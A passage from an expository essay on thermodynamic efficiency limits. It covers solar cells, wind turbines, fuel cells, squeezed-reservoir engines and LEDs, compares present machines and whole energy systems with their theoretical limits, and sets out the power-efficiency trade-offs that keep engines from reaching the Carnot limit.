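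Practical problems appear long before the number of layers becomes large. The layers usually form a single circuit and must all carry the same current, but a change in the colour of daylight alters how much current each one generates. Peters (2023), in *Practical limits of multijunction solar cells*, calculates that in Denver this limits the efficiency achievable without concentrating sunlight to 51% and the best number of layers to fewer than nine.

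The 86.8% comes from a compromise between absorbing light and emitting it. A simpler converter shows how this works. Suppose sunlight at 6,000 K heats a black plate to temperature T, and a perfect engine runs between the plate and surroundings at 300 K. The plate radiates part of the energy back to the sun, so the efficiency is

(1 − (T/6,000)⁴)(1 − 300/T).

A hotter plate lets the engine turn more of its heat into work, but it also radiates more energy away. The best temperature is 2,544 K, where the plate keeps 96.8% of the energy it absorbs and the engine turns 88.2% of that into work, for an overall efficiency of 85.4%. Giving each colour of light a separate absorber, each at its own best temperature, raises the limit to 86.8%.

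This is the highest efficiency for reciprocal systems, in which light can retrace any path it has taken. A non-reciprocal system could exceed it by using a device called a circulator to pass sunlight to one absorber and send that absorber's glow to a second, cooler one, where another engine would use it. Buddhiraju and colleagues describe such a chain, which the physicist Harald Ries proposed. Two stages would give an efficiency of 90%, and an unlimited number 93.3%.

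The Landsberg limit can be derived without assuming a solar cell. Light carries a third more entropy per joule than heat conducted at the same temperature, so 100 joules of sunlight at 6,000 K bring 4/3 × 100/6,000, or 0.0222 joules per kelvin, of entropy. At least this much entropy must go to the surroundings, which at 300 K takes 6.7 joules of heat. That leaves at most 93.3 joules as work.

Non-reciprocal optics are at an early stage. *Nonreciprocity in transmission mode with planar structures for arbitrarily polarized light* (2024) mentions the first experiments on non-reciprocal absorption and emission, and explains that a stack at the Landsberg limit would need cells that absorb on one side and emit from the other. The gain in a realistic stack may be modest. *Transition Metal Dichalcogenides Multijunction Solar Cells Toward the Multicolor Limit* (2026) considers a family of layered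 semiconductors with a restricted range of band gaps. Non-reciprocity would raise the efficiency limit of a 50-layer stack under fully concentrated sunlight from about 63.4% to at least 67.7%. It would not raise the limit for a single layer.

Raizen, Barr and Helal (2026), in *Photonic Maxwell's demon as an energy resource*, propose trapping sunlight in a box instead. The walls let visible light in but reflect infrared, and a black material inside absorbs the visible light and re-emits it as infrared, most of which can't escape. The box sorts photons without measuring them, and the change of wavelength creates the entropy that the second law requires. Raizen and colleagues accept 93.3% as the ceiling. So far they have only simulated the box, and it would need extremely good mirrors. If a trapped photon has a 1% chance of useful conversion on each pass, the box can use 91% of the light with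 walls that reflect 99.9% of the infrared, but only about half with walls that reflect 99%. The mirrors and the black material are reciprocal, so the 86.8% limit seems to apply to this version of the box.

The Landsberg limit assumes that light sent back to the source is lost, which is reasonable for the sun. But *Heat meets light on the nanoscale* (2016) points out that a hot emitter on Earth can reabsorb the light that a nearby cell returns to it. If only the energy the emitter loses counts as input, the maximum efficiency rises to the Carnot limit, which is 95% between 6,000 K and 300 K. Marti and Araújo note that a solar converter can reach 95% by this count only when it sends back as much light as it receives, and then it produces no power.

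### Wind turbines and the air that goes round them

A rotor in open air can capture at most 16/27, or 59.3%, of the kinetic energy in the wind that would otherwise cross the area its blades sweep. The German physicist Albert Betz published this limit in 1920. A rotor can't take all the energy from the air, because the air would then stop behind the rotor and block the air that follows. Slowing the air too much also makes more of it flow around the rotor.

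Suppose the wind arrives at speed v₁ and leaves at v₂. The force on the rotor equals the momentum that the air loses each second, and the power is this force times the speed of the air at the rotor. This power must equal the kinetic energy the air loses, which is possible only if the speed at the rotor is the average of v₁ and v₂. With x for v₂/v₁, the share of the energy captured is

½ (1 + x)(1 − x²).

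A wind turbine captures the most power when the wind slows to two-thirds of its original speed at the rotor and one-third behind it. A wind of 12 metres per second should therefore slow to 8 at the rotor and 4 behind it. Two-thirds as much air then passes through the rotor's area as would without the rotor, and this air gives up 8/9 of its kinetic energy. The turbine can therefore capture at most 2/3 × 8/9 = 16/27 of the power the wind would carry through that area if the rotor were not there.

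An ideal turbine thus takes 89% of the energy of the air that goes through it. Betz's limit is lower mainly because it is a percentage of a larger total, which includes the energy of air that flows round the rotor. The best large turbines capture about 50% of that total at favourable wind speeds, roughly 85% of Betz's limit. Drag on the blades and swirl in the air behind them cause part of the remaining loss.

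Betz's proof assumes that the air loses its energy at a single rotor. Two rotors of the same size, one well behind the other, can together capture up to 16/25, or 64%, of the power in the wind through the area of one rotor. To reach this maximum in a wind of 10 metres per second, the air must slow to 8 at the front rotor, 6 between the two, 4 at the rear rotor and 2 behind it. The front rotor then captures 51.2% and the rear one 12.8%. With more and more rotors in line, the maximum approaches two-thirds. These totals exceed Betz's limit, but placing a second rotor behind the first is a poor use of it, because in undisturbed air it could capture up to 59.3% of the power in the wind through its own area.

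Betz's limit also assumes that only the rotor pushes on the air, which is not true of a turbine in a duct. A duct that widens towards the back draws extra air through the rotor. Suppose a rotor of 10 square metres sits in a duct with an opening of 20 square metres at the back, and captures 90% of the wind energy that would have crossed 10 square metres. That exceeds Betz's limit of 59.3% for the rotor's area, but it is only 45% of the energy that would have crossed the area of the duct's opening. Measured results for ducted turbines are generally below 59.3% when calculated for the duct's area, so a plain turbine with longer blades could often do as well.

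Water turbines in narrow channels can exceed the limit by much more, because the channel walls stop the water from spreading out. Chris Garrett and Patrick Cummins showed in 2007 that if turbines fill a fraction b of the channel's cross-section, the maximum is

(16/27) / (1 − b)².

For turbines that fill a quarter of the channel, this comes to 105%. The figure can pass 100% because the formula counts only the kinetic energy of the current as input. The water also rises a little upstream of the turbines, and they use the energy from this difference in height. A turbine that fills the whole channel works like a dam and can produce no more than the weight of the water times the distance it falls.

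### Fuel cells and the Carnot limit

The Carnot limit doesn't apply to fuel cells because they don't turn the fuel's energy into heat first. In a common type of hydrogen fuel cell, hydrogen gives up its electrons at one electrode. The electrons travel through an outside circuit to the other electrode, where they rejoin the hydrogen as it combines with oxygen to make water. The cell can work at the same temperature throughout, although a Carnot engine would produce no work without a temperature difference.

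The second law still sets a limit. Burning one mole of hydrogen (2 grams) at 25 °C and letting the steam condense releases 286 kilojoules. The liquid water has 163 joules per kelvin less entropy than the hydrogen and oxygen had, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. At 298 K this takes 49 kilojoules of heat. The other 237 can become electricity, and the ceiling is

237 / 286 = 83%.

A heat engine would need a steady supply of heat at about 1,750 K to have the same ceiling in these surroundings.

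The percentage depends on how engineers count the fuel's energy. Many leave out the heat that steam releases when it condenses and count only 242 kilojoules for hydrogen, so the same 237 kilojoules of electricity comes to 98%. For some fuels the limit is above 100% even when the full heat of combustion is counted. Formic acid releases 255 kilojoules per mole when it burns, but an ideal fuel cell could produce 270 kilojoules of electricity from it. The products have more entropy than the fuel and oxygen, so the cell can absorb 15 kilojoules of heat from its surroundings and turn that into electricity too, but only while it uses up fuel.

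### Engines with specially prepared reservoirs

Some quantum physicists have described heat engines that exceed the Carnot limit for their two temperatures. These engines usually take energy from a reservoir that is not simply hot, often a squeezed one. In an ordinary hot reservoir, a vibrating object jitters by the same amount at every phase of its vibration. Squeezing makes the jitter smaller at one phase and larger at another, which raises the average energy without adding entropy.

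If squeezing multiplies the average energy of the vibrations by s, the limit for such an engine becomes

1 − T_c/(s T_h),

as long as the temperatures are high enough for the vibrations to behave almost classically. With T_h at 600 K, T_c at 300 K and s at 1.5, this is 66.7%, compared with a Carnot limit of 50%. In 2017 Jan Klaers and colleagues at ETH Zurich demonstrated an engine of this type, a tiny vibrating beam that they drove with squeezed electrical noise.

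The extra work comes from whoever prepared the reservoir. In the example, the squeezed reservoir supplies 150 joules, made up of 100 joules of heat at 600 K and 50 joules of work used to squeeze it. A perfect engine recovers the 50 joules of work and turns half of the heat into another 50, so its output is 100 of the 150 joules, or 66.7%. Subtracting the work used for squeezing leaves a net gain of 50 joules from 100 joules of heat, which is exactly the Carnot limit.

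The formula allows an engine to run even with both reservoirs at 600 K. Its efficiency is then 33.3%, or 50 joules of work from 150 joules of heat, but this only returns the work done to squeeze the reservoir. A squeezed reservoir could still be useful if it already existed for another reason, but a fair comparison has to count the exergy it supplies.

### A light-emitting diode above 100%

In 2012 Parthiban Santhanam and two colleagues at MIT measured a light-emitting diode (LED) that gave out more energy as light than it took in as electricity. At 135 °C, it emitted 69 trillionths of a watt of infrared light while using 30 trillionths of a watt of electricity, an efficiency of 230%.

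In an LED, electrons fall across a band gap and emit photons, the reverse of what happens in a solar cell. The voltage in this experiment was so low that it supplied only a tiny part of each photon's energy. Heat in the crystal supplied the rest by lifting electrons to higher energies. At very low voltages, halving the voltage halves the light output but cuts the electrical power to a quarter, so the efficiency doubles.

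The missing 39 trillionths of a watt came from the diode's heat, and the equipment that kept the diode at 135 °C replaced that heat. The LED was working as a heat pump that delivered its heat as light. The second law allows this because the light carries entropy away.

As with other heat pumps, the limit depends on how far the device has to raise the temperature. A heat pump that moves heat from 408 K (135 °C) to 410 K could deliver at most 205 units of heat per unit of work (410/2). A comparable limit applies to a diode at 408 K whose light is only as intense as the glow of a body at 410 K. For brighter light, the limit falls towards 100%. An ordinary indicator LED uses several hundred million times as much electricity as the one in the experiment, so the result did not show that a bright lamp could be 230% efficient.

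### A test for any claimed limit

A claimed limit applies only to a class of designs if some device could do the same job without satisfying one of the assumptions in the limit's proof. Landauer's limit is an example, because its proof assumes that a computer erases information, and a reversible computer would in principle avoid most of this erasure.

A new design can escape a limit only by breaking an assumption that the proof needs. The title of Shockley and Queisser's paper mentions the p–n junction, the boundary between two differently treated regions that separates the charges in most solar cells, but Guillemoles and colleagues point out that an efficient cell doesn't need one. A cell that separated charges in a new way would still be subject to the same limit, because the calculation depends on the balance between absorbing and emitting light.

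It is also easy to overlook that two designs do different jobs. A solar cell under a strong lens needs direct sunshine and loses most of its output under cloud. A hydrogen fuel cell can't replace a coal-fired boiler unless someone first makes the hydrogen, and the energy lost in making it belongs in the comparison. When a device seems to beat a limit, it helps to draw a boundary around the whole arrangement, including anything prepared in advance, and count all the energy and entropy that cross it. This reveals the work used to prepare a squeezed reservoir, the heat an LED absorbs and the difference in water level across a tidal turbine.

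The limit that remains after this accounting applies to every device. A superintelligence might well find assumptions that people have overlooked in the limits below it. In solar power, that could allow much higher efficiency, since the limit for any device is 2.8 times the limit for one absorber in plain sunlight. A hydrogen fuel cell has much less room for improvement, because its 83% limit already applies to any device that uses hydrogen and oxygen in surroundings at 25 °C.

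## How far present machines are from their limits

A large transformer already passes on about 99.7% of the electricity it receives, so even a superintelligence could barely improve it. A plant that captures carbon dioxide from the air uses about seven times the theoretical minimum, which leaves much more to gain. The table gives rounded figures for eight jobs. The ratio compares the energy that the best present machine uses with what a perfect one would need. (A kilowatt-hour, or kWh, is 3.6 million joules, and a gigajoule, or GJ, is a billion.)

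| Job | Theoretical limit | Best in use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the voltage of electricity (large transformer) | 100% | about 99.7% | 1.003 |
| Electricity to motion (very large motor) | 100% | about 99% | 1.01 |
| Making ammonia | 20 GJ per tonne | about 28 GJ | 1.4 |
| Natural gas to electricity | 104% | 64.2% | 1.6 |
| Electricity to white light (LED) | about 400 lumens per watt | about 210 lumens | 1.9 |
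| Making aluminium from its oxide | 8.1 kWh per kilogram | about 16 kWh | 2.0 |
| Making fresh water from seawater | 0.75 kWh per cubic metre | about 2.5 kWh | 3.3 |
| Capturing carbon dioxide from air | 0.44 GJ per tonne | about 3.2 GJ of exergy | 7 |

### What each limit assumes

Electricity and motion are entirely exergy, so the efficiency limit for transformers and motors is 100%. Smaller motors are slightly less efficient than the 99% in the table. *Technical limits for energy conversion efficiency* (Paoli and Cullen, 2019) gives an efficiency of 96.8% for the best industrial motors of 10 to 200 kilowatts, and estimates that better magnetic materials, lubricants and designs could raise it to about 98%. That would remove more than a third of the loss but save little more than 1% of the electricity.

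A combined-cycle power station burns gas in one turbine and uses the hot exhaust to make steam for another. Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant* gives the record efficiency as 64.18%, which Siemens Energy achieved at Keadby in England in 2024. GE held a record in 2016 with 62.22% at Bouchain in France, so the best plants gained about two percentage points in eight years. The comparison is rough because some figures don't subtract the power the station itself uses. GE Vernova gives 63.08% for a Japanese plant without subtracting that power. A station that opened in Türkiye in May 2026 should exceed 63% with that power subtracted, according to the trade magazine POWER.

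The efficiency limit for these stations is above 100% because engineers usually leave the heat of condensing steam out of the fuel's energy, as many do for fuel cells. *A country-level primary-final-useful (CL-PFU) energy and exergy database* (Brockway, Heun and colleagues, 2024) puts the exergy of natural gas at 1.04 times its energy counted this way, so the Keadby plant has an exergy efficiency of about 62%.

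Keadby's record also slightly exceeds the 64% ceiling calculated earlier for a stream of gas that cools from 1,800 K to 300 K. But a gas turbine compresses its air before burning the fuel, which heats the air to perhaps 750 K, so all the heat from the fuel enters above that temperature. If the burning fuel then raises the gas to 1,900 K, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of

1 − 300 × ln(1,900/750)/(1,900 − 750),

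or about 76%.

The limit for lighting depends partly on the human eye, because lumens measure how bright light looks. A watt of pure green light gives 683 lumens, but white light also needs red and blue, which look dimmer for the same power. Paoli and Cullen therefore put the limit for white light between 348 and 414 lumens per watt, depending on how natural colours should look under it. Their benchmark for the best lamp, from 2015, was 107 lumens per watt. The best household bulbs now on sale give about 210, so the ratio of the limit to the best lamp has roughly halved since then.

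Ammonia, the raw material for nitrogen fertiliser, stores most of the energy used to make it. At 25 °C, turning water and nitrogen into ammonia and oxygen takes at least 339 kilojoules per mole of ammonia, or 20 GJ per tonne. A fuel cell could in principle recover all of this energy. The best plants use about 28 GJ of natural gas per tonne, so a perfect design could save only about 8 GJ per tonne.

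Smelters make aluminium by passing a current through alumina (aluminium oxide) dissolved in molten salt. At 25 °C, splitting the alumina takes at least 8.1 kWh (29.3 million joules) per kilogram of metal. The best smelters use a little over 12 kWh of electricity per kilogram. They also consume about 0.4 kg of carbon from their electrodes, which contains nearly 4 kWh of chemical energy, so counting only the electricity would overestimate their efficiency.

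Most new desalination plants push seawater against a membrane that lets water through but holds back salt. Left alone, fresh water would flow through the membrane into the seawater, and it takes about 27 bar, or 27 times atmospheric pressure, to stop it. Moving a cubic metre of water the other way against that pressure takes 2.7 million joules, or 0.75 kWh. This minimum applies if the plant extracts only a little fresh water from each litre of seawater. The remaining brine gets saltier as more water leaves it, so for a share r of the water the minimum is

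(0.75/r) × ln(1/(1 − r)).

A plant that extracts half the water from seawater needs at least 1.04 kWh per cubic metre. If it applies the same pressure throughout, that pressure must be high enough for the saltiest brine, about 54 bar, which raises the minimum to 1.5 kWh. A plant that raises the pressure in steps can use less than 1.5 kWh. The 2.5 kWh in the table includes the energy used to draw in and clean the seawater, which none of these minimums cover.

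Carbon dioxide makes up about 430 of every million molecules of air. The least work needed to separate a mole of it from air is RT ln(1/x), where R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin, and x is the share of molecules that are carbon dioxide. At 298 K this is 19.2 kilojoules per mole, or 0.44 GJ per tonne. This minimum assumes that the plant removes only a small part of the carbon dioxide in the air passing through it and delivers it at atmospheric pressure. A typical capture plant design might use 2 GJ of electricity and 6 GJ of heat at 100 °C per tonne. Only a fifth of that heat is exergy, the energy that could be converted to work, so the total is 3.2 GJ, about seven times the minimum. Counting all the heat would make the ratio 18. These are design values, and working plants may well use more.

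A perfect design would cut the energy used for desalination by at most 70%, and for every other job in the table except air capture by at most half. Solar cells and wind turbines are about as close to their limits, but computers are much further from theirs. The total savings would still be large, because the world uses huge amounts of electricity and makes huge amounts of ammonia and aluminium.

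### Whole energy systems

Whole energy systems look much less efficient than the best individual machines. Researchers track energy through these systems in three stages. Primary energy is what people take from nature, such as crude oil. Final energy is what customers buy, such as petrol or electricity. Useful energy is what a device delivers, such as the motion of a car or the warmth from a radiator.

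Gilli, Nakicenovic and Kurz (1996), in *First- and Second-Law Efficiencies of the Global and Regional Energy Systems*, made one of the first such estimates for the whole world, using 1990 data. They divided the world into 11 regions, took primary and final energy from international statistics, and estimated how efficiently each region turned final energy into useful energy. Where data were missing, they interpolated from other regions based on income per person. They then multiplied each kind of useful energy by the share of it that is exergy, such as 6.8% for the heat in a room, 33% for cooking, 67% for industrial heat at 600 °C and 99% for transport.

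Only about a tenth of the primary exergy became useful exergy. Useful exergy was 5% of the final energy used in homes, shops and offices, compared with 15% in transport and 27% in industry. The figure for buildings is low mostly because fuel is burned there to produce low-temperature heat. For example, a gas boiler with an energy efficiency of 90% has an exergy efficiency of only 6%.

Cullen and Allwood reached a similar result with a different method. In an earlier paper, *The efficient use of energy* (2010), they had mapped the world's energy from fuels through engines, burners and motors to the services people want. They then compared the energy each kind of device uses with the theoretical minimum for its job. Overall, conversion was 11% efficient, so perfect devices would cut demand by 89%. This method accounts for how much energy flows through each kind of device as well as how inefficient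 the device is. In his thesis, Cullen ranks burners for wood and other biomass as the most important devices to improve, followed by refrigeration, gas burners and petrol engines.

The newest worldwide estimate seems to come from Brockway and colleagues, whose database covers 152 countries and 85 kinds of energy-converting device, including human and animal muscle. They found that the share of primary exergy converted to useful exergy rose from 12% in 1971 to 16% in 2020. At that rate, the share would take more than a century to double.

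Devices improved, and the share of final exergy that became useful rose from 15% to 23%. A fall in the share of primary exergy that reached customers, from 79% to 70%, partly offset this gain. That share fell mainly because the world burned more fossil fuel to make electricity. Growth in air conditioning also held the average down, because air conditioners have a low exergy efficiency even when they move several units of heat per unit of electricity.

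Because the methods differ, the rise from about 10% in the study by Gilli and colleagues to 16% does not measure progress. For 1990, Brockway and colleagues estimated the efficiency of converting final to useful exergy at 19%, compared with 15% in the earlier work, partly because they assumed more efficient vehicles. They had detailed national data on how people use energy in only 24 countries, and filled the gaps with data from similar countries. They think better data would change individual countries' results more than the world total.

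Heating and cooling at everyday temperatures explain much of the difference between energy and exergy. These uses made up 43% of the world's useful energy on average between 1971 and 2020, but only 5.5% of its useful exergy, according to Brockway and colleagues.

### Why estimates of the possible saving differ so much

Paoli and Cullen estimated that the United Kingdom would use 25% less final energy if all its energy-converting devices worked at their technical limits, compared with 89% less if the devices were perfect. They defined a technical limit as the best efficiency a device could reach despite unavoidable losses such as friction. They ignored cost and counted only improvements that would not make a device bulkier or heavier for the same power.

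For turbines, boilers and coolers, they built physical models and set each design parameter to the best value they thought achievable. For piston engines, motors and lamps, which are harder to model, they estimated how far engineers could reduce each loss. They then applied the results to British energy use in 2013, drawing 5,000 random samples to allow for the uncertainty in each figure.

| Device | Typical in use | Best available | Technical limit |
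|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol car, fuel to wheels | 15–23% | 36.5% | 56–62% |
| Jet engine | 30–40% | 41% | 54–58% |
| Industrial electric motor | 81–96% | 96.8% | about 98% |
| Boiler in a building | 80–93% | 93% | 93–101% |
| Air conditioner | 550–850% | 850% | 900–1,100% |
| Home lighting, lumens per watt | 50–80 | 107 | 284–350 |

Some of these limits are more reliable than others. The limit for petrol cars assumes that engines could compress their fuel and air by a factor of 30 or more, which would require stronger materials. For motors in shops and offices, Paoli and Cullen list a best available efficiency of 96.5%, which is above their limit of about 95%, so at least one figure must be wrong. The errors are probably small compared with the difference between 25% and 89%.

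Most of that difference comes from how Paoli and Cullen treat heating. They measure energy efficiency, by which a good boiler is nearly perfect, and they replace each device only with a better one of the same kind. Gilli and colleagues note that a heating boiler has almost no room for improvement, whereas a heat pump still has some. Replacing a boiler with a heat pump would save far more energy than any better boiler could, but the 25% doesn't include that saving.

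The same restriction leaves out electric cars. If a power station turns 60% of its fuel's energy into electricity, and 80% of that reaches the wheels after losses in the power lines and the car's charger, battery and motor, then 48% of the fuel's energy moves the car. That is more than twice the share in a typical petrol car. Paoli and Cullen acknowledge that electrification would change their results considerably.

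Most of the saving Paoli and Cullen found requires no new inventions. If every device in Britain matched the best available in its class, final energy use would fall by about 16%, nearly two-thirds of the saving possible at the technical limit. They conclude that for most technologies, spreading the best existing devices matters more than improving on them. The exceptions are gas turbines and lamps, where the gap between the best device and the technical limit was larger than the gap between the typical device and the best one. Later developments in lamps have supported this finding.

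This limits what greater skill at design could achieve by itself. Somebody has already designed a 96.8% efficient motor, but factories that use worse ones haven't replaced them. Gilli and colleagues estimated that industrial countries replace nearly 80% of their equipment and buildings in 20 years, though houses can last for more than a century. A superintelligence could help by making the best devices cheaper to build and install. There may also be a lot of neglected work to do on heat pumps. In a doctoral thesis, Paoli compared the number of patents for each device with the energy it could save, and found that heat pumps and air coolers had relatively few.

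### Passive systems and the services people want

People want heat and motion for the services they provide, such as a warm room or a trip to work. Cullen calls the things that provide these services passive systems, in contrast to the conversion devices that supply them with useful energy. For example, a house holds heat for a while before losing it to the outdoors, and a car body carries people while losing energy to air resistance and the tyres.

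A machine can be close to its limit while the service it supplies uses far more energy than necessary, because the passive system it drives, such as a pipe, is wasteful. For example, a 96% efficient motor might pump water through a pipe that is too narrow. Replacing the motor with a perfect one would save 4% of the electricity. At a fixed flow, the energy lost to friction in a pipe falls roughly with the fifth power of its width, so a pipe 20% wider would cut that loss by about 60%.

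Suppose a house needs 10 kilowatts of heat on a cold day, when the room is at 20 °C and the air outside is at 0 °C. A 90% efficient gas boiler burns 11.1 kilowatts of fuel to supply this heat. The owner replaces the boiler with a heat pump that delivers 4 units of heat per unit of electricity. The heat pump draws 2.5 kilowatts, and a 60% efficient gas-fired power station burns 4.2 kilowatts of fuel to generate that. The owner then insulates the house and seals its draughts, cutting the heat loss by 80%. The house now needs 2 kilowatts of heat, so the heat pump draws 0.5 kilowatts and the power station burns 0.83 kilowatts of fuel.

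| House | Heat needed (kW) | Fuel burned (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Gas boiler, original walls | 10 | 11.1 |
| Heat pump, original walls | 10 | 4.2 |
| Heat pump, well insulated | 2 | 0.83 |
| Perfect machines, original walls | 10 | 0.66 |

Fuel use falls by a factor of 13.3, although no machine in the example exceeds any limit or sets a record. If the power lines lost 8% of the electricity, the factor would be about 12. The heat pump and the power station together contribute a factor of 2.7, and the insulation a factor of 5. That 80% cut in heating demand is demanding but not unusual for a new building. The Passive House standard allows 15 kWh of heating per square metre a year, while many old houses in cold countries need well over 100.

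The last row of the table shows the fuel that ideal machines would need to heat the house without insulation. An ideal heat pump would deliver 14.7 units of heat per unit of work, and an ideal power station would turn all of the gas's exergy into electricity. Together they would use 0.66 kilowatts of fuel, about a fifth less than ordinary machines use for the insulated house. In this example, insulation saves nearly as much fuel as perfecting all the machines that supply the heat.

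The second law of thermodynamics sets a minimum for the power needed to supply 10 kilowatts of heat, but not for the power needed to keep a house warm. A house that lost no heat would need no heating, and Gilli and colleagues use such a house to explain why they could not give the last stage of the energy system a definite efficiency. The law also sets no minimum for the energy needed to travel on level ground. A car needs energy to speed up, but in principle it could recover all of that energy when it stops, and the air resistance it meets depends on its shape and speed.

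Estimates of how much passive systems could save therefore depend on what counts as practical and acceptable. In a 2011 paper with Allwood and Edward Borgstein, Cullen used engineering models to estimate that practical changes could save 73% of the energy. The largest savings came from better insulation and lighter vehicles. Some of these changes would affect people's lives more than a new boiler does, since insulated walls take up space and a light, streamlined car may be smaller.

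Savings from devices and from passive systems multiply. If devices reached the technical limits that Paoli and Cullen calculated for Britain, and passive systems achieved the 73% saving, energy use would fall to 0.75 × 0.27, or about 20% of its present level. This estimate is rough because it combines a British figure with a global one. It also excludes the gain from replacing boilers with heat pumps. Gilli and colleagues thought efficiency might in theory improve as much as twentyfold, based on rough estimates that only about 40% of useful energy is needed for the services it provides.

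Total energy use may fall by less than these figures, because people tend to use more of a service when it becomes cheaper, or spend the savings on something else that uses energy. According to Paoli and Cullen, this rebound usually cancels less than 30% of the expected energy saving in developed economies. Even a rebound of that size can make a large difference when the saving is large. If warmer rooms, extra flights and other purchases cancelled 30% of the saving from the insulated house, the owner's total fuel use would be 3.9 kilowatts instead of 0.83, less than a threefold reduction from the original level.

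## What it costs to come close to a limit

An engine that reached the Carnot limit would deliver no power. Heat flows at a useful rate only across a clear drop in temperature, and every such drop wastes some of the work the heat could have done. A machine close to its limit therefore has to be slow or large for the power it delivers.

### Why a perfect engine delivers no power

The French physicist Jacques Yvon worked this out for nuclear power stations in 1955. Zhao and Ma (2025), in *Revisiting Endoreversible Carnot Engine*, retell his argument. Hot fluid from the reactor, at temperature T_h, heats steam through a metal wall. The steam reaches a lower temperature T_m, and heat crosses the wall at a rate Γ(T_h − T_m), where Γ measures how well the wall conducts. Yvon assumed that everything beyond the wall works perfectly, so the engine turns a share 1 − T_c/T_m of this heat into work. Its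 power is

P = Γ(T_h − T_m)(1 − T_c/T_m).

Suppose the fluid is at 600 K, the cooling water is at 300 K, and the wall passes 1 kilowatt for each kelvin of difference:

| Steam temperature | Heat through the wall | Efficiency | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 K | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 588 K | 12 kW | 49% | 5.8 kW |
| 545 K | 55 kW | 45% | 24.5 kW |
| 424 K | 176 kW | 29.3% | 51.5 kW |
| 350 K | 250 kW | 14.3% | 35.7 kW |
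| 300 K | 300 kW | 0 | 0 |

In the first row the engine is perfect, but the steam is as hot as the fluid, so no heat crosses the wall. In the last row heat pours in, but the steam is no warmer than the cooling water and can do no work. The power peaks when T_m is √(T_h T_c), and the efficiency is then

1 − √(T_c/T_h).

For these temperatures, the efficiency at maximum power is 29.3%, compared with a Carnot limit of 50%. The formula is named after Frank Curzon and Boye Ahlborn, who derived it in 1975 for an engine that also has a temperature drop on the cold side. Their short paper started a new branch of thermodynamics, according to *The First Fifty Years of Finite-Time Thermodynamics* (Andresen and Salamon, 2025). Zhao and Ma show that the formula is so simple because how well the two walls conduct heat changes the amount of power, but not the efficiency at which it peaks.

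### Why the Curzon–Ahlborn efficiency is not a universal limit

The formula assumes that the only losses occur where heat enters and leaves the engine, that heat flows in proportion to the temperature difference, and that the operator wants as much power as possible. An operator who pays for fuel will usually run the engine more slowly and get a higher efficiency.

*Optimization Modeling of Irreversible Carnot Engine* recounts that Curzon and Ahlborn thought their formula described existing engines well. They compared it with a British coal-fired station that was 36% efficient, where the formula gives 40%, and a Canadian nuclear station that was 30% efficient, where it gives 28%. The nuclear station had therefore already exceeded the formula's figure.

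Other rules for heat flow give different efficiencies at maximum power. Izumida (2026), in *Beyond low-dissipation regime*, considers an engine in which heat flows in proportion to the difference in inverse temperature (1/T) between the two sides. Between 600 K and 300 K, its efficiency at maximum power ranges from 25% to 33.3%, depending on which side conducts heat better. For small temperature differences, most models give an efficiency at maximum power of about half the Carnot limit. Izumida derives the condition under which the next term in the formula also matches. Apertet, Ouerdane and colleagues (2016), in *True nature of the Curzon-Ahlborn efficiency*, argue that the Curzon-Ahlborn formula is specific to a particular kind of engine.

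*Maximum-Power Stirling-like Heat Engine with a Harmonically Confined Brownian Particle* describes a direct counterexample, an engine made from a single microscopic particle in a trap. At maximum power, this engine always exceeds the Curzon–Ahlborn efficiency. The 2016 review *Fundamental aspects of steady-state conversion of heat to work at the nanoscale* mentions several more counterexamples.

### The general trade-off between power and efficiency

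In 2011 Giuliano Benenti, Keiji Saito and Giulio Casati pointed out that the usual theory of small temperature differences does not forbid an engine in a magnetic field from combining the Carnot efficiency with finite power. Shiraishi, Saito and Tasaki (2016), in *Universal trade-off relation between power and efficiency for heat engines*, ruled out this combination for ordinary engines. They proved that any flow of heat between an engine and its surroundings creates entropy. If heat enters at a rate J, entropy must grow at a rate of at least J²/Θ, where Θ depends on the engine, so doubling the flow quadruples the minimum rate.

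The trade-off takes two more steps. An engine with efficiency η and Carnot limit η_C creates J(η_C − η)/T_c of entropy per second, because that is what its missing work amounts to. This has to be at least J²/Θ, so J can be at most Θ(η_C − η)/T_c. Multiplying by the efficiency gives the power:

P ≤ (Θ/T_c) η(η_C − η).

As the efficiency approaches the Carnot limit, the last factor goes to zero, and so does the maximum power. If the limit is 50%, raising the efficiency from 49% to 49.5% halves the maximum power. Θ grows in proportion to the size of the engine, so a designer can recover the lost power by building a bigger one.

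The proof covers engines that obey classical mechanics and whose past behavior doesn't change how their surroundings affect them, which includes practically every engine in use. *Hierarchy of entropy production and thermodynamic trade-off relations in non-Markovian systems* (2026) derives an inequality of the same form for cases where past behavior does have this effect. For engines whose losses are inversely proportional to the time each cycle takes, *Exact bound of power-efficiency trade-off in finite-time thermodynamic cycles* (2025) gives the exact maximum power at any chosen efficiency.

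Quantum engines may be able to get closer to the Carnot limit without losing power, because Θ can grow faster than their size. *Approaching Carnot Efficiency at Finite Power* (Toma, Noguchi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a superconducting circuit in which two microwave cavities exchange photons in pairs. With N photons in the cavities, Θ grows as N². Doubling N can therefore double the power while halving the distance to the Carnot limit, which no classical engine can do. Nobody has built the circuit, but Toma and colleagues simulated it with up to 15 photons. Their analysis holds only while few photons leak out and the couplings stay weak, so N cannot grow indefinitely.

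### Steady output as a third requirement

Random thermal motion makes the output of a very small engine fluctuate. Pietzonka and Seifert (2017), in *Universal trade-off between power, efficiency, and constancy in steady-state heat engines*, proved that an engine running between two constant temperatures cannot combine finite power, an efficiency close to the Carnot limit and a steady output. If Δ measures the fluctuations (the variance of the average power over a long period, multiplied by the length of the period), then

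Δ ≥ 2kT_c P η/(η_C − η).

At fixed power, the fluctuations must grow without bound as the efficiency nears the Carnot limit. Pietzonka and Seifert illustrate this with a model solar cell made of a speck of semiconductor that holds one electron at a time. Speeding up the electron's useful jumps and suppressing the wasteful ones brings the cell close to the Carnot limit at finite power, but its output becomes increasingly erratic.

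These fluctuations matter more in small machines. For an engine running at 49% efficiency with a limit of 50%, the typical fluctuation is as large as the average output over any period in which the engine does 98kT_c of work. That would be a serious defect in a molecular machine. In a 1-kilowatt engine, the required fluctuation over one second is only about 20 trillionths of the average, so losses in the heat exchangers would become a problem long before the fluctuations did.

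Pietzonka and Seifert left open whether cyclic engines could escape the bound. In 2018 Viktor Holubec and Artem Ryabov described a model of one that does. *Power-efficiency-stability trade-off in quantum information engines* (2025) finds that a quantum engine that uses information, through measurement and feedback, can have a steadier output than the corresponding heat engine.

### Erasing a bit quickly

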